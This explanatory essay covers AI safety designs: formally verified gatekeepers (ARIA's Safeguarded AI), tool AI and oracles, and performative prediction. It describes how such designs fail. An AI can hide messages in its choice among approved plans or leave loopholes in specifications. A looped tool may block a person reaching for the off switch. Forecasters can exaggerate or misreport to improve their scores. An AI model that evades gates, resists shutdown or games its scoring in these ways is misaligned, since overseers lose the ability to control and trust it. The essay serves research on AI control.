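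Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would have to include both. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. The verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which is itself a hard research problem.

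Using a measurable substitute for harm creates a different problem, because an AI could improve the measure without reducing the harm. Hospital admissions, for example, usually rise when more people get hurt, but an AI told to keep admissions low could do so by making hospitals harder to reach. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A rough substitute may be fine for monitoring a weak system, but a system that is good at finding unusual plans will also be good at finding the cases where the substitute fails.

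The same problem exists in software, even though no one has to define injury or illness. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post by Andrew Dickson, one reader agrees that programmers could prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that attackers can't change what it does. Proving that the program won't damage something else is much harder. It might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover every system the program might reach, including undiscovered bugs. It would be easy to specify that the program must never affect anything, but such a program would be useless.

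"Do not harm people" is this harder kind of requirement, because it protects the world from the system. Omohundro says in the same discussion that he focuses on the opposite task, protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI.

Researchers have also tried to learn specifications from human behaviour. They assume that a person is trying to maximise some reward and try to infer what it is. Even with unlimited data, they often can't narrow it down to one reward. Someone who takes the bus every day may want to save money or may dislike driving, and these motives would lead to different choices if the fare doubled. The learned reward is usually another network that nobody can interpret, so even with a proof that an AI follows it, people would not know what the AI will do.

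Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical, partly by proving that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. That result alone would not be decisive, because verifying the ACAS Xu networks belongs to the same class of problems and Katz and colleagues still completed 130 proofs.

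### What narrower specifications achieve

For each application, Ammann wants engineers to list the states that the system must not enter and specify separately what it should accomplish, rather than formalise everything people value. The verifier then checks that the system reaches its goal while avoiding the forbidden states.

This can work even when parts of the system have no clear specification. Nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a car's camera software always recognises one. But engineers can formalise "the car does not hit a pedestrian" for the car as a whole, because it is a statement about positions and speeds. They can also rank their rules, so that avoiding people matters more than staying in lane.

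Such a specification also differs from the rewards that AIXI pursues, because Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy it completely. If the rule is that a power grid's frequency must stay between, say, 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, a controller that keeps it there gains nothing under that rule by seizing more resources. The controller's task may still give it something to maximise, such as profit, but only within those limits.

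The list of limits can still be too short, so Russell's warning about omissions applies here too. A controller might keep the frequency in range by cutting off power to a hospital. Engineers would then add a rule about hospitals, and perhaps another about water pumps. But a grid controller can only operate certain switches and generators, so engineers have a reasonable chance of finding most of the ways it could do damage. They have much less chance with a chatbot that can say anything to anyone.

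Another option is a rule that forbids more than necessary. Omohundro had no simple quantity that limits the harm a new virus can do, but Ammann suggests something close to one. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect it, so a verifier could model each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch about 200 nanometres across. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect people. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

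Ammann admits that the whole scheme is too hard for current technology, but it is far more realistic than simulating a human body for years. It also covers less than "safe for humans", since a virus that destroyed the world's wheat would pass.

### Who should write them

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to contain "societal risk criteria", which people would ideally choose through collective deliberation. This is because engineers can calculate what it would cost to make blackouts rarer, but have no special authority to decide how many a town should put up with. The criteria can take the form of a curve that sets how often events of each size may happen. A power grid's specification might allow a blackout of 1,000 homes once a year, but a blackout of a million homes only once a century.

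Ammann sought social scientists to work on this part of the problem. The questions include how to let affected groups deliberate over risks and which formulas could combine conflicting preferences. The aim is for specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

An advantage of a written specification over training a model on a list of principles is that outsiders can inspect exactly what the verifier enforces. Most of them can't read probabilistic logic, so Ammann wants AI systems to generate examples of what a draft specification would permit. A hospital manager who can't follow the formula can still judge an example in which the hospital loses power for ten minutes.

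The people who bear the risks should probably set the limits, and specialists should translate them. Independent critics should then look for harmful plans that the translation allows.

### A proof about a model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that proofs are about systems of symbols, not the world. His best evidence is self-driving cars. Companies have invested heavily in them, lives are at stake, and engineers already formally verify parts of the software, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people listed threats and worked out directly whether each is serious.

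Dickson also accuses supporters of promising failure rates of 0%, which is unfair to the 2024 framework because it explicitly allows bounds above zero. But these bounds depend on the model as much as a proof does.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's own knowledge may be stored in its weights in a form nobody can audit. They concede elsewhere that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI.

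Ammann's answer is more practical, and begins with sound over-approximation. The model can be vague as long as it allows for everything that can really happen. For example, it can guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. The 40% chance of the drone moving towards the wall is also an upper limit. If the true chance is always one in three, the real risk of ever touching the wall is about one in a million. The model then overstates the risk by a factor of about 300, which might lead the verifier to reject a good controller but never to approve a bad one. But if the true chance is 50%, which is above the model's limit, the drone is certain to hit the wall eventually, even though every step of the proof was correct.

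Engineers can treat people in the same way, by allowing for a range of behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. Assuming a wider range is safer, but it makes safety harder to prove. If engineers assume that a pedestrian might leap in front of a car at any moment, the verifier can't approve any car that moves.

Ammann next proposes shorter horizons and a simple backup controller. Suppose the drone never moves more than one metre in a second, and a basic program can always land it within two seconds. If that program takes over at least three metres from the wall, the drone will land at least one metre from it. The gate can therefore let the AI fly freely when the drone is at least four metres from the wall, because one second later the drone will still be at least three metres away. If the drone is any closer, the gate hands control to the backup. Engineers no longer have to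 prove anything about the AI's controller, and even a hostile AI could not fly the drone into the wall.

The last safeguard is a run-time monitor, which compares the system's actual behaviour with what the model allows. If the drone moves 1.5 metres in a second, the model's one-metre limit was wrong, and the monitor switches to the backup. There is plenty of time for this if the drone started 15 metres from the wall. If it started four metres away, it is now 2.5 metres away and would hit the wall within two more seconds at that speed. A monitor detects an error only after it has happened, so it helps only if the system still has room to recover.

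Guaranteed Safe AI also needs a safe fallback. A drone can land, but switching off a power grid causes the blackout that people want to avoid, so the grid's backup has to be a conventional controller that can keep it running. Some outputs, such as a persuasive message, have no backup because nobody can make a person forget them.

A gate also leaves the AI free to choose among the outputs that pass. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, the AI could hide a 10-bit message in its choice, and it could send more with every decision. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the approved solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Few engineering problems have a single acceptable solution, so engineers would more often have to settle for limiting the number of choices.

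Ammann's example of a good simplified model is the simulation used to train Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to simulate, and the engineers approximated it well enough by adding three springs to their model. Ammann notes that nobody proved a limit on the model's error. A robot can win with a model that is usually right, but a guarantee requires a limit on how wrong the model can be.

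### Where the objection still holds

Dickson is right that no proof can show that the wind will stay below its ceiling. Engineers have to judge that from measurement and physics, and they may be wrong.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, but for a drone the new problem is easier. The wind doesn't get harder to model when engineers install a better AI, so they can use the same model to check the next controller. They also have long experience of how such models fail.

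The move helps much less when the AI deals mostly with people. The world model would have to allow for how people might respond to arguments from a system more persuasive than anyone they have met. If it allowed for every possible response, the verifier would block almost everything.

Ammann accepts much of this, and thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and no dominant chaotic effects, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots. It is also meant only for AI that can't discover and exploit new physical principles, because the model would not include them. Within these limits, a good gate could control even a badly motivated AI. People would also have to make sure that such an AI could act only through a gate. The British government's research programme originally set out to build support for that idea.

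### The gatekeeper that ARIA planned

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, committed £59 million to the idea and appointed Dalrymple to direct the work. Dalrymple's original plan, *Safeguarded AI*, is subtitled "Constructing safety by design". According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), researchers would use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that kept other AI agents within agreed limits in tasks such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA intended to demonstrate a scalable version in one such field by the end of the programme.

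The programme had three branches. One would develop tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another would give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. The third would apply the results. ARIA hoped that if the results worked in business, they would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning branch in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities ARIA was about to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably reject every applicant. When he mentioned this shortly before applications closed, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the branch immediately. The chief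 executive agreed, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

That forecast has held up well. The 2024 paper proposed training a specialised AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it could write proofs without learning much about the outside world. Less than a year after the cancellation, Claude, a general-purpose model, wrote the proofs for 123 software libraries.

ARIA then changed the applications too. The original plan depended partly on the possibility that companies might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, so that a gatekeeper could offer a safer way to use it. ARIA writes on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the pace of progress ended up "falsifying the hypothesis". A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can use an equally powerful AI without one.

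ARIA dropped the next round of funding for physical systems such as grids but let the first projects finish. In one of these, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains. This is useful groundwork, but the cancelled round was supposed to put such models to use.

### The turn to cybersecurity

Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple staying on as an adviser, and published the new plan in May 2026. Ammann says the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient to powerful AI, starting with the software that critical infrastructure depends on.

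The world model is likely to be easiest to build for this kind of work. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits its claims to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires", and engineers can in principle describe everything a program might do with those bits. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes an encouraging precedent, a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter with a crew. Expert attackers failed to break the software.

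But ARIA cites an estimate that purely technical attacks account for only 30 to 40% of the cost of cybercrime. The rest comes from attacks that involve deceiving people or compromising suppliers, which even perfect code would not prevent.

ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "Blue Teams", which would build and verify software, and one "Red Team", which would attack it. The teams were to work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for review. ARIA included a Red Team because a specification may be incomplete or rest on assumptions that fail in use. Such attacks are a sensible way to look for errors that a proof checker can't detect, and builders of gatekeepers for physical systems should use them too.

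ARIA planned to start the first projects in September 2026 and finish them by the end of November 2027. It was still accepting Blue Team applications in the autumn, with a deadline of 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA promised on its updated *Safeguarded AI* page to announce the first teams "in the coming months", so there are no attack results yet by which to judge the approach.

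ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists active theory teams working on the formal certification of AI agents and on certificates like the drone's risk score, though several other projects have closed. Together, the theory teams are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages that people and AI systems would use to write world models, specifications and proofs.

ARIA gave up on the original demonstration for reasons of timing and politics, so none of this shows that a gatekeeper would fail. But the most ambitious claim, that a gatekeeper could make a very powerful AI both safe and useful in the physical world, remains untested.

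The new plan also relies on AI systems to help write the specifications. Ammann lists it as an open question whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If one stopped being steerable, a proof checker would still reject its false proofs, but it would accept a valid proof even if the model had left a loophole in the specification.

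## Tool AI and oracles: systems that only answer

Guaranteed Safe AI puts a verifier between an AI and the world. An older proposal puts a person there instead. The AI works out the options and displays them, and people choose. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this "tool AI" in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent.

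### A map service as the model

Karnofsky's example, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software isn't built to maximise anything through what it displays, so nothing in its design would lead it to trick the driver.

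Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data | Show the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives |
| **Agent** | The same | Carry out the action |

He said that in most software, programmers can choose either second step. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list candidate answers with a score for each. He therefore expected AGI to work as a tool by default, and thought such a tool could help researchers learn how to build a safe agent.

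Karnofsky answered several objections. If an AGI had to improve itself, he said, programmers could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement to get a better tool. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend what to collect. Some people also objected that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would probably ignore research on making agents safe, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching agents.

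### Yudkowsky's reply: finding the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied the same year that both steps hide most of the difficulty.

Karnofsky had described the first step as a program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome and keeps the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. For harder problems, a program needs clever ways to decide where to look. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to study the puzzle's structure and invent a new algorithm. A tool that could plan better than people in every field would have to do this kind of research itself, including writing new code.

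This shows that a useful tool needs powerful search, but not that it needs a goal in the world. A cube solver searches an enormous number of positions and then prints some moves. But a search for plans in the real world will find the instrumental steps that Omohundro described, because those steps work. A tool asked how to keep a company profitable might recommend gaining control of its regulator. The tool wouldn't carry out the plan, so safety would depend on whether the person reading it noticed the problem.

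### A plan too complex to check

If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. In Yudkowsky's more serious example, a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People can't verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to trust the answer.

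Users could ask for plans they can understand, but then the tool needs a way to choose between explanations. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Whether a tool would give such an answer depends on what it scores:

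- If it scores how accurate the user's beliefs are after reading the report, it may favour forecasts that come true because the user read them.
- If it scores how well things turn out, it may favour a useful falsehood.
- If it scores only the plan, and a fixed procedure displays the result, it has no reason to do either.

Karnofsky had the last design in mind, and it addresses the worry about manipulation well. A fixed display works for Google Maps because a route fits on a map, but a plan may have 10,000 steps, of which the user will read only about 20. Some part of the system then has to select which 20 to show, and it could leave out the drawback the user would have cared about most, even without any motive to hide it.

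People can sometimes check an answer they don't understand. If a tool outputs the supposed factors of a huge number, anyone with a computer can multiply them. Scientists can make the cancer protein and test it on cells, then on animals, before giving it to a patient. This works when tests are cheap and failures can be reversed. It works much less well for a plan to reorganise a country's economy, because people can't try it on a small scale first.

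### Oracles

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses a similar idea, the oracle, which is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper considers ways to control an oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Karnofsky objected that the literature treated an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, whereas a tool would have no motives and so no reason to escape. The difference matters because an agent with goals might use its answers to pursue them. For example, an oracle that tries to maximise its number of correct answers could steer people towards asking easy questions or making the world easier to predict.

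Both proposals depend on people continuing to check the answers. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they will check before following its advice. For example, a driver who has often been given good directions is unlikely to check them against a map.

### Drexler's many services

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were mostly discussing a single very capable system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that researchers had been wrong to model advanced AI on a single rational mind. He proposes many separate services, each with a bounded task, that together could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services.

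Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* uses Google Translate as an example of a tool AI. A much improved version might translate better than any person, but it would still be a translation program with no goal of doing anything else.

To design a hospital this way, people might use one service to propose layouts, another to calculate whether the floors will hold and a third to estimate costs. People would then choose between the results. Each service would receive only the information it needed, and engineers could test each one separately. They could also compare the calculations of two independently built services, which would help when a plan is too complex for a person to check.

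Drexler's proposal allows agents with bounded tasks. But if someone connects the design service to a purchasing service and a construction robot, and tells the whole system to keep building hospitals, the system becomes an agent with an unbounded task. So Drexler's design helps only if people also control how the services are connected.

### Does rational behaviour imply a goal?

Some researchers suspected that tools would be unstable for a mathematical reason. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, then for a banana, then for an apple. They have an apple again but have lost three pennies.

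John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, which rule out cyclic preferences, acts as if maximising the expected value of a numerical score called a utility function. A very intelligent AI would presumably avoid obvious losses, so it might seem that it must be an agent with a goal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this doesn't follow, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action. Then define:

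*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system's program would choose *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets the maximum score of 1 at every step. This is true even of a robot that only twitches. The robot won't defend its power supply, because *U* only describes what it already does. A robot that planned to maximise its number of future twitches would have a reason to defend its power supply, but the theorem doesn't establish which kind of robot an intelligent system will be.

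*There are no coherence theorems* adds that arguments like the one about fruit aren't theorems, since they need further assumptions that may be false. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still creates pressure towards goals. This is plausible for a system that already pursues outcomes, because it can get more of what it pursues by removing its inconsistencies, but that gives no reason to expect the same pressure on a system that pursues nothing.

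Shah is right that the mathematics doesn't rule out an intelligent tool. He also thought people would probably build agents anyway, for practical reasons.

### A loop around a tool

The simple loop that Hatfield-Dodds warned about in *Formal Verification is Overrated* needs only a few lines. As soon as a company releases a tool, somebody can ask it which action would be best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. A short program does the rest:

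```
while True:
    situation = read_sensors()
    action = tool("What should the robot do next to " + goal + "?", situation)
    robot.do(action)
```

The tool is unchanged and still has no preference about outcomes, but the combination is an agent, so Russell's coffee argument applies to it. If someone reaches for the off switch, the tool's most accurate answer to the next question may be to block that person's hand.

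Karnofsky's case for tools relies on programmers being able to easily replace "carry out the action" with "show the action", but if so, they can just as easily change it back.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool could become an agent without anyone planning it. Someone asks a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent.

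The loop is a serious problem only for tools that can answer general questions about what to do next. A loop around Google Maps, for example, produces a car that follows directions. A company that hosts a general model on its own computers can watch for loops and block some of them, but not once it has published the model for others to run.

### Competition from agents

Hatfield-Dodds objects that people can turn tools into agents. Branwen, whose essay first appeared in 2016, argues that competition will push them to do it.

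A person who approves every action takes time, and the cost of waiting grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes per decision:

| Time the AI needs | Total with review | Total without review | Gain from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times faster |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times faster |
| 1 second | 10 minutes 1 second | 1 second | 601 times faster |

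The reviewer may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people played with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. From around 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake.

Yudkowsky had already noted that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture automatically, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

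A reviewer can still be worth the delay if an unreviewed mistake would be very expensive. A commenter on *AI safety without goal directed behavior* similarly argues that an agent is less economically efficient if it might cause a catastrophe, so a safer alternative doesn't have to match it in other respects. But this affects a company's choice only if the company recognises the risk and expects to bear the cost.

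Branwen also argues that agents will be more *intelligent* than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no person had tried. And since an agent can always choose just to answer, in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

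This argument is weaker than the economic one. It shows that learning by trial and error is useful, but the finished program doesn't have to act. AlphaGo can suggest moves to a human player, who then chooses. Many of Branwen's other examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine more closely, and these don't require any goal in the outside world.

### From chat models to agents, 2023 to 2026

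At first, ChatGPT displayed answers for people to use or ignore, much as Karnofsky had pictured. People almost immediately began running such models in loops. In March 2023 a programmer released Auto-GPT, which gave GPT-4 a goal and called it repeatedly to choose and carry out the next step. Auto-GPT attracted huge interest but often repeated itself without making progress. The loop was trivial, as Hatfield-Dodds says, but GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough to make a useful agent.

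That changed quickly. METR, which evaluates AI models, times tasks by how long they take skilled people and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, that length was about five minutes. By March 2025, it was about an hour for the best models. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, reported up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks. The last two figures are hard to compare exactly because the tasks changed, but the growth is far too large to be explained by that change.

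Time horizons measure what agents can do, but Anthropic's own use is more direct evidence of whether people use them. The company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Other industries may adopt agents more slowly, because Anthropic sells these agents and software is unusually easy to check automatically.

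*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation as Branwen: companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

Branwen's economic prediction has held up very well. Drexler had expected narrow tools to win commercially, but the most successful agents run on general models. Still, people often give these agents bounded tasks of the kind Drexler described. For example, when Claude wrote proofs for 123 libraries, a separate program checked every proof. Anthropic's engineers no longer write most of their work line by line, but they still direct and review it. People therefore still supervise agents without approving every step, and it is unclear whether competition will end that supervision too.

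### Rules for keeping AI a tool

If competition favours agents, a developer's decision to build only tools won't be enough. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, therefore proposes laws. He says the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A "Tool AI" lacks at least one of these or has it under firm control. AlphaGo is intelligent and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow. An oracle could be general and intelligent and still be a Tool AI, as long as it remained passive.

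Aguirre would allow some autonomy if developers could guarantee limits on what the system does, ideally by formal proof. For instance, programmers could prove that the loop above stops whenever someone presses a button. They would also need to prove that the robot can't keep people away from the button, which is much harder.

Aguirre's plan has four main parts:

- **Reporting:** Developers would report the computation used for any model above 10²⁵ operations in training or 10¹⁸ operations per second in use.
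- **Caps:** Governments would initially limit the total computation behind any AI output to 10²⁷ operations, and the running speed to 10²⁰ per second.
- **Liability:** Developers of systems with all three properties would pay for any harm, even if nobody could prove negligence. Developers who showed that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would face ordinary liability.
- **Licences:** More capable systems would need stronger evidence of safety. At the top level, developers would have to provide numerical guarantees *before* building the system.

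The caps are the easiest part to enforce, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Chips could also carry hardware that reveals roughly where they are. If a chip returns a signed message within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometres away, since the signal can't travel faster than light.

But a cap on computation limits how powerful a model is without preventing anyone from running it as an agent. The cap also gets weaker as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, after five years developers could use 10²⁷ operations to do what had previously taken about 10²⁹.

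Liability addresses the competition between tools and agents more directly. Suppose a company saves $1 million a year by removing its reviewers, but this creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so a company that had to pay for it would keep the reviewers. But a company worth only $500 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year and it still comes out ahead by removing them. This limit is a good reason for Aguirre's further proposals, which include personal liability for executives and court orders to halt dangerous work.

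The plan would also need agreement between countries, at least to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre says China and the United States would each have to decide not to build it, then agree on how to verify that the other was complying. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a stricter proposal that would put all frontier development under a single international organisation.

The hardest case for these rules is a general and highly capable system that its developer describes as passive. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build such a system without people being able to make it autonomous easily. A regulator could reasonably refuse to treat a model as passive if a four-line loop would turn it into an agent, but then most of today's leading chat models would not count as passive.

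He suggests training models to be poor at long-term planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Limiting planning would also make the models less useful for many of the problems people want solved. Avoiding questions about what to do depends on recognising them. An oracle that refused to say what the robot should do next might still predict what a skilled operator would do next, and the loop would work just as well with that answer.

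## Predictors whose answers change what they predict

An oracle that only makes forecasts can still influence events, because people act on what they read. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) credits the sociologist Robert Merton with coining the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a bank run. If depositors hear that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which makes it fail.

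### How accuracy can favour a bank run

Suppose a newspaper asks an AI how likely a bank is to suffer a run this month, and prints the answer. If the answer is 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%, but if the answer is 98%, they panic and the chance is 98%, so either forecast would be accurate once printed.

To reward accuracy, developers use a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. One common rule is squared error. A run counts as 1 and no run as 0, and the error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. When a forecast *p* is also the true probability, a run happens with probability *p* and gives an error of (1 − *p*)². Otherwise the error is *p*². The average is:

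*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The expected error is 0.09 for the forecast of 10% and 0.0196 for the forecast of 98%. A system that picks the forecast with the lower expected error therefore picks 98% and causes the run. Nobody rewarded it for harming banks, but it was rewarded for accuracy, and the outcome is easier to predict when the forecast makes a run almost certain.

A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the chance that it comes true. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to "performative utterances", a philosopher's term for statements that change the world instead of describing it. Publishing a forecast can also make it false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads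 a government to impose social distancing. If the government acts whenever the forecast is above 50%, and distancing always works, then no forecast can be correct, because a high forecast prevents the rise and a low one allows it.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely honest

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability it actually assigns. Squared error and the logarithmic rule that developers use to train language models are both proper. But they guarantee this only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when it does. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes about the event once the forecast is published.

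If a forecast *p* leads to a true probability *q*, the expected squared error is:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Normally a forecaster can reduce only the first. If *q* depends on *p*, the forecaster can also reduce the second by choosing a forecast that makes the event more predictable.

Suppose the only honest forecast is 70%, and every 10 points added to the forecast raise the true chance by 2.5 points. The honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.21. A forecast of 80% makes the true chance 72.5% and has an expected squared error of 0.205, so the predictor scores better by exaggerating. This happens because a small exaggeration adds only a tiny squared inaccuracy, but changes the event's predictability in proportion to the exaggeration. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that,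 under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is 0% or 100%.

They also give a bank example. Under their formula for how depositors react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. But a forecast of 100% has the lowest expected squared error, even though it makes the chance of a run 94.6%. Its expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%.

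*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022) compares the forecaster to a trader who has bought many contracts that pay out if some event happens. Because the trader now gains from the event, they may buy more contracts at a loss if that makes the event more likely.

A different scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the honest one, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. No rule does this for questions with three or more possible answers. Even the yes-or-no rules must penalize the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on them might forecast badly where the penalty is small.

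Even a scoring rule that produced only honest forecasts would still leave both 10% and 98% available. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld prove that any proper scoring rule that treats both outcomes alike favours the self-fulfilling forecast further from 50%, here 98%. A designer could protect the bank with a rule that favours low forecasts, but would then face the problem of specification again, because they would need to know which outcome people want for every question.

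### Forecasters that compete

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct set of forecasts always exists if the forecasts affect the outcome only through the response. But the forecaster can now influence which response people choose.

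*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single number, the best-scoring answer is 70%. The patient then gets no extra care, and the expected squared error is 0.13. Any higher forecast would trigger the extra care and give an expected squared error of at least 0.41.

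Suppose the unit asks for both numbers instead. The honest answers are 90% without the care and 20% with it, so the patient gets the care and the expected error is 0.16. If the forecaster reports that care would raise the risk to 95%, the unit withholds it. Only the 90% forecast is then tested, and the expected error falls to 0.09. The false forecast improves the score, and nobody discovers it was false because the patient never gets the care.

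Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each one relative to the others, so that their scores always add up to zero. For each option, the unit believes the most favourable forecast. Suppose both forecasters report 95% if care is given, and one switches to the honest 20%. The unit now provides the care. The honest forecaster's expected error is 0.16 and the other's is about 0.72, so the honest forecaster scores much better. A forecaster also no longer gains by steering the unit towards predictable outcomes, because the other forecaster can predict them more easily too.

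Hudson proves that when no forecaster can do better by changing its own answers, the decision-maker always picks the option it would have picked if it knew the truth. In Hudson's small simulations, with eight options and eight outcomes, models trained only for their own accuracy steered the decision towards predictable options, and their forecasts became less accurate across the options as a whole. Competition between forecasters prevented this, and mostly stopped the steering in models that had already learned to do it.

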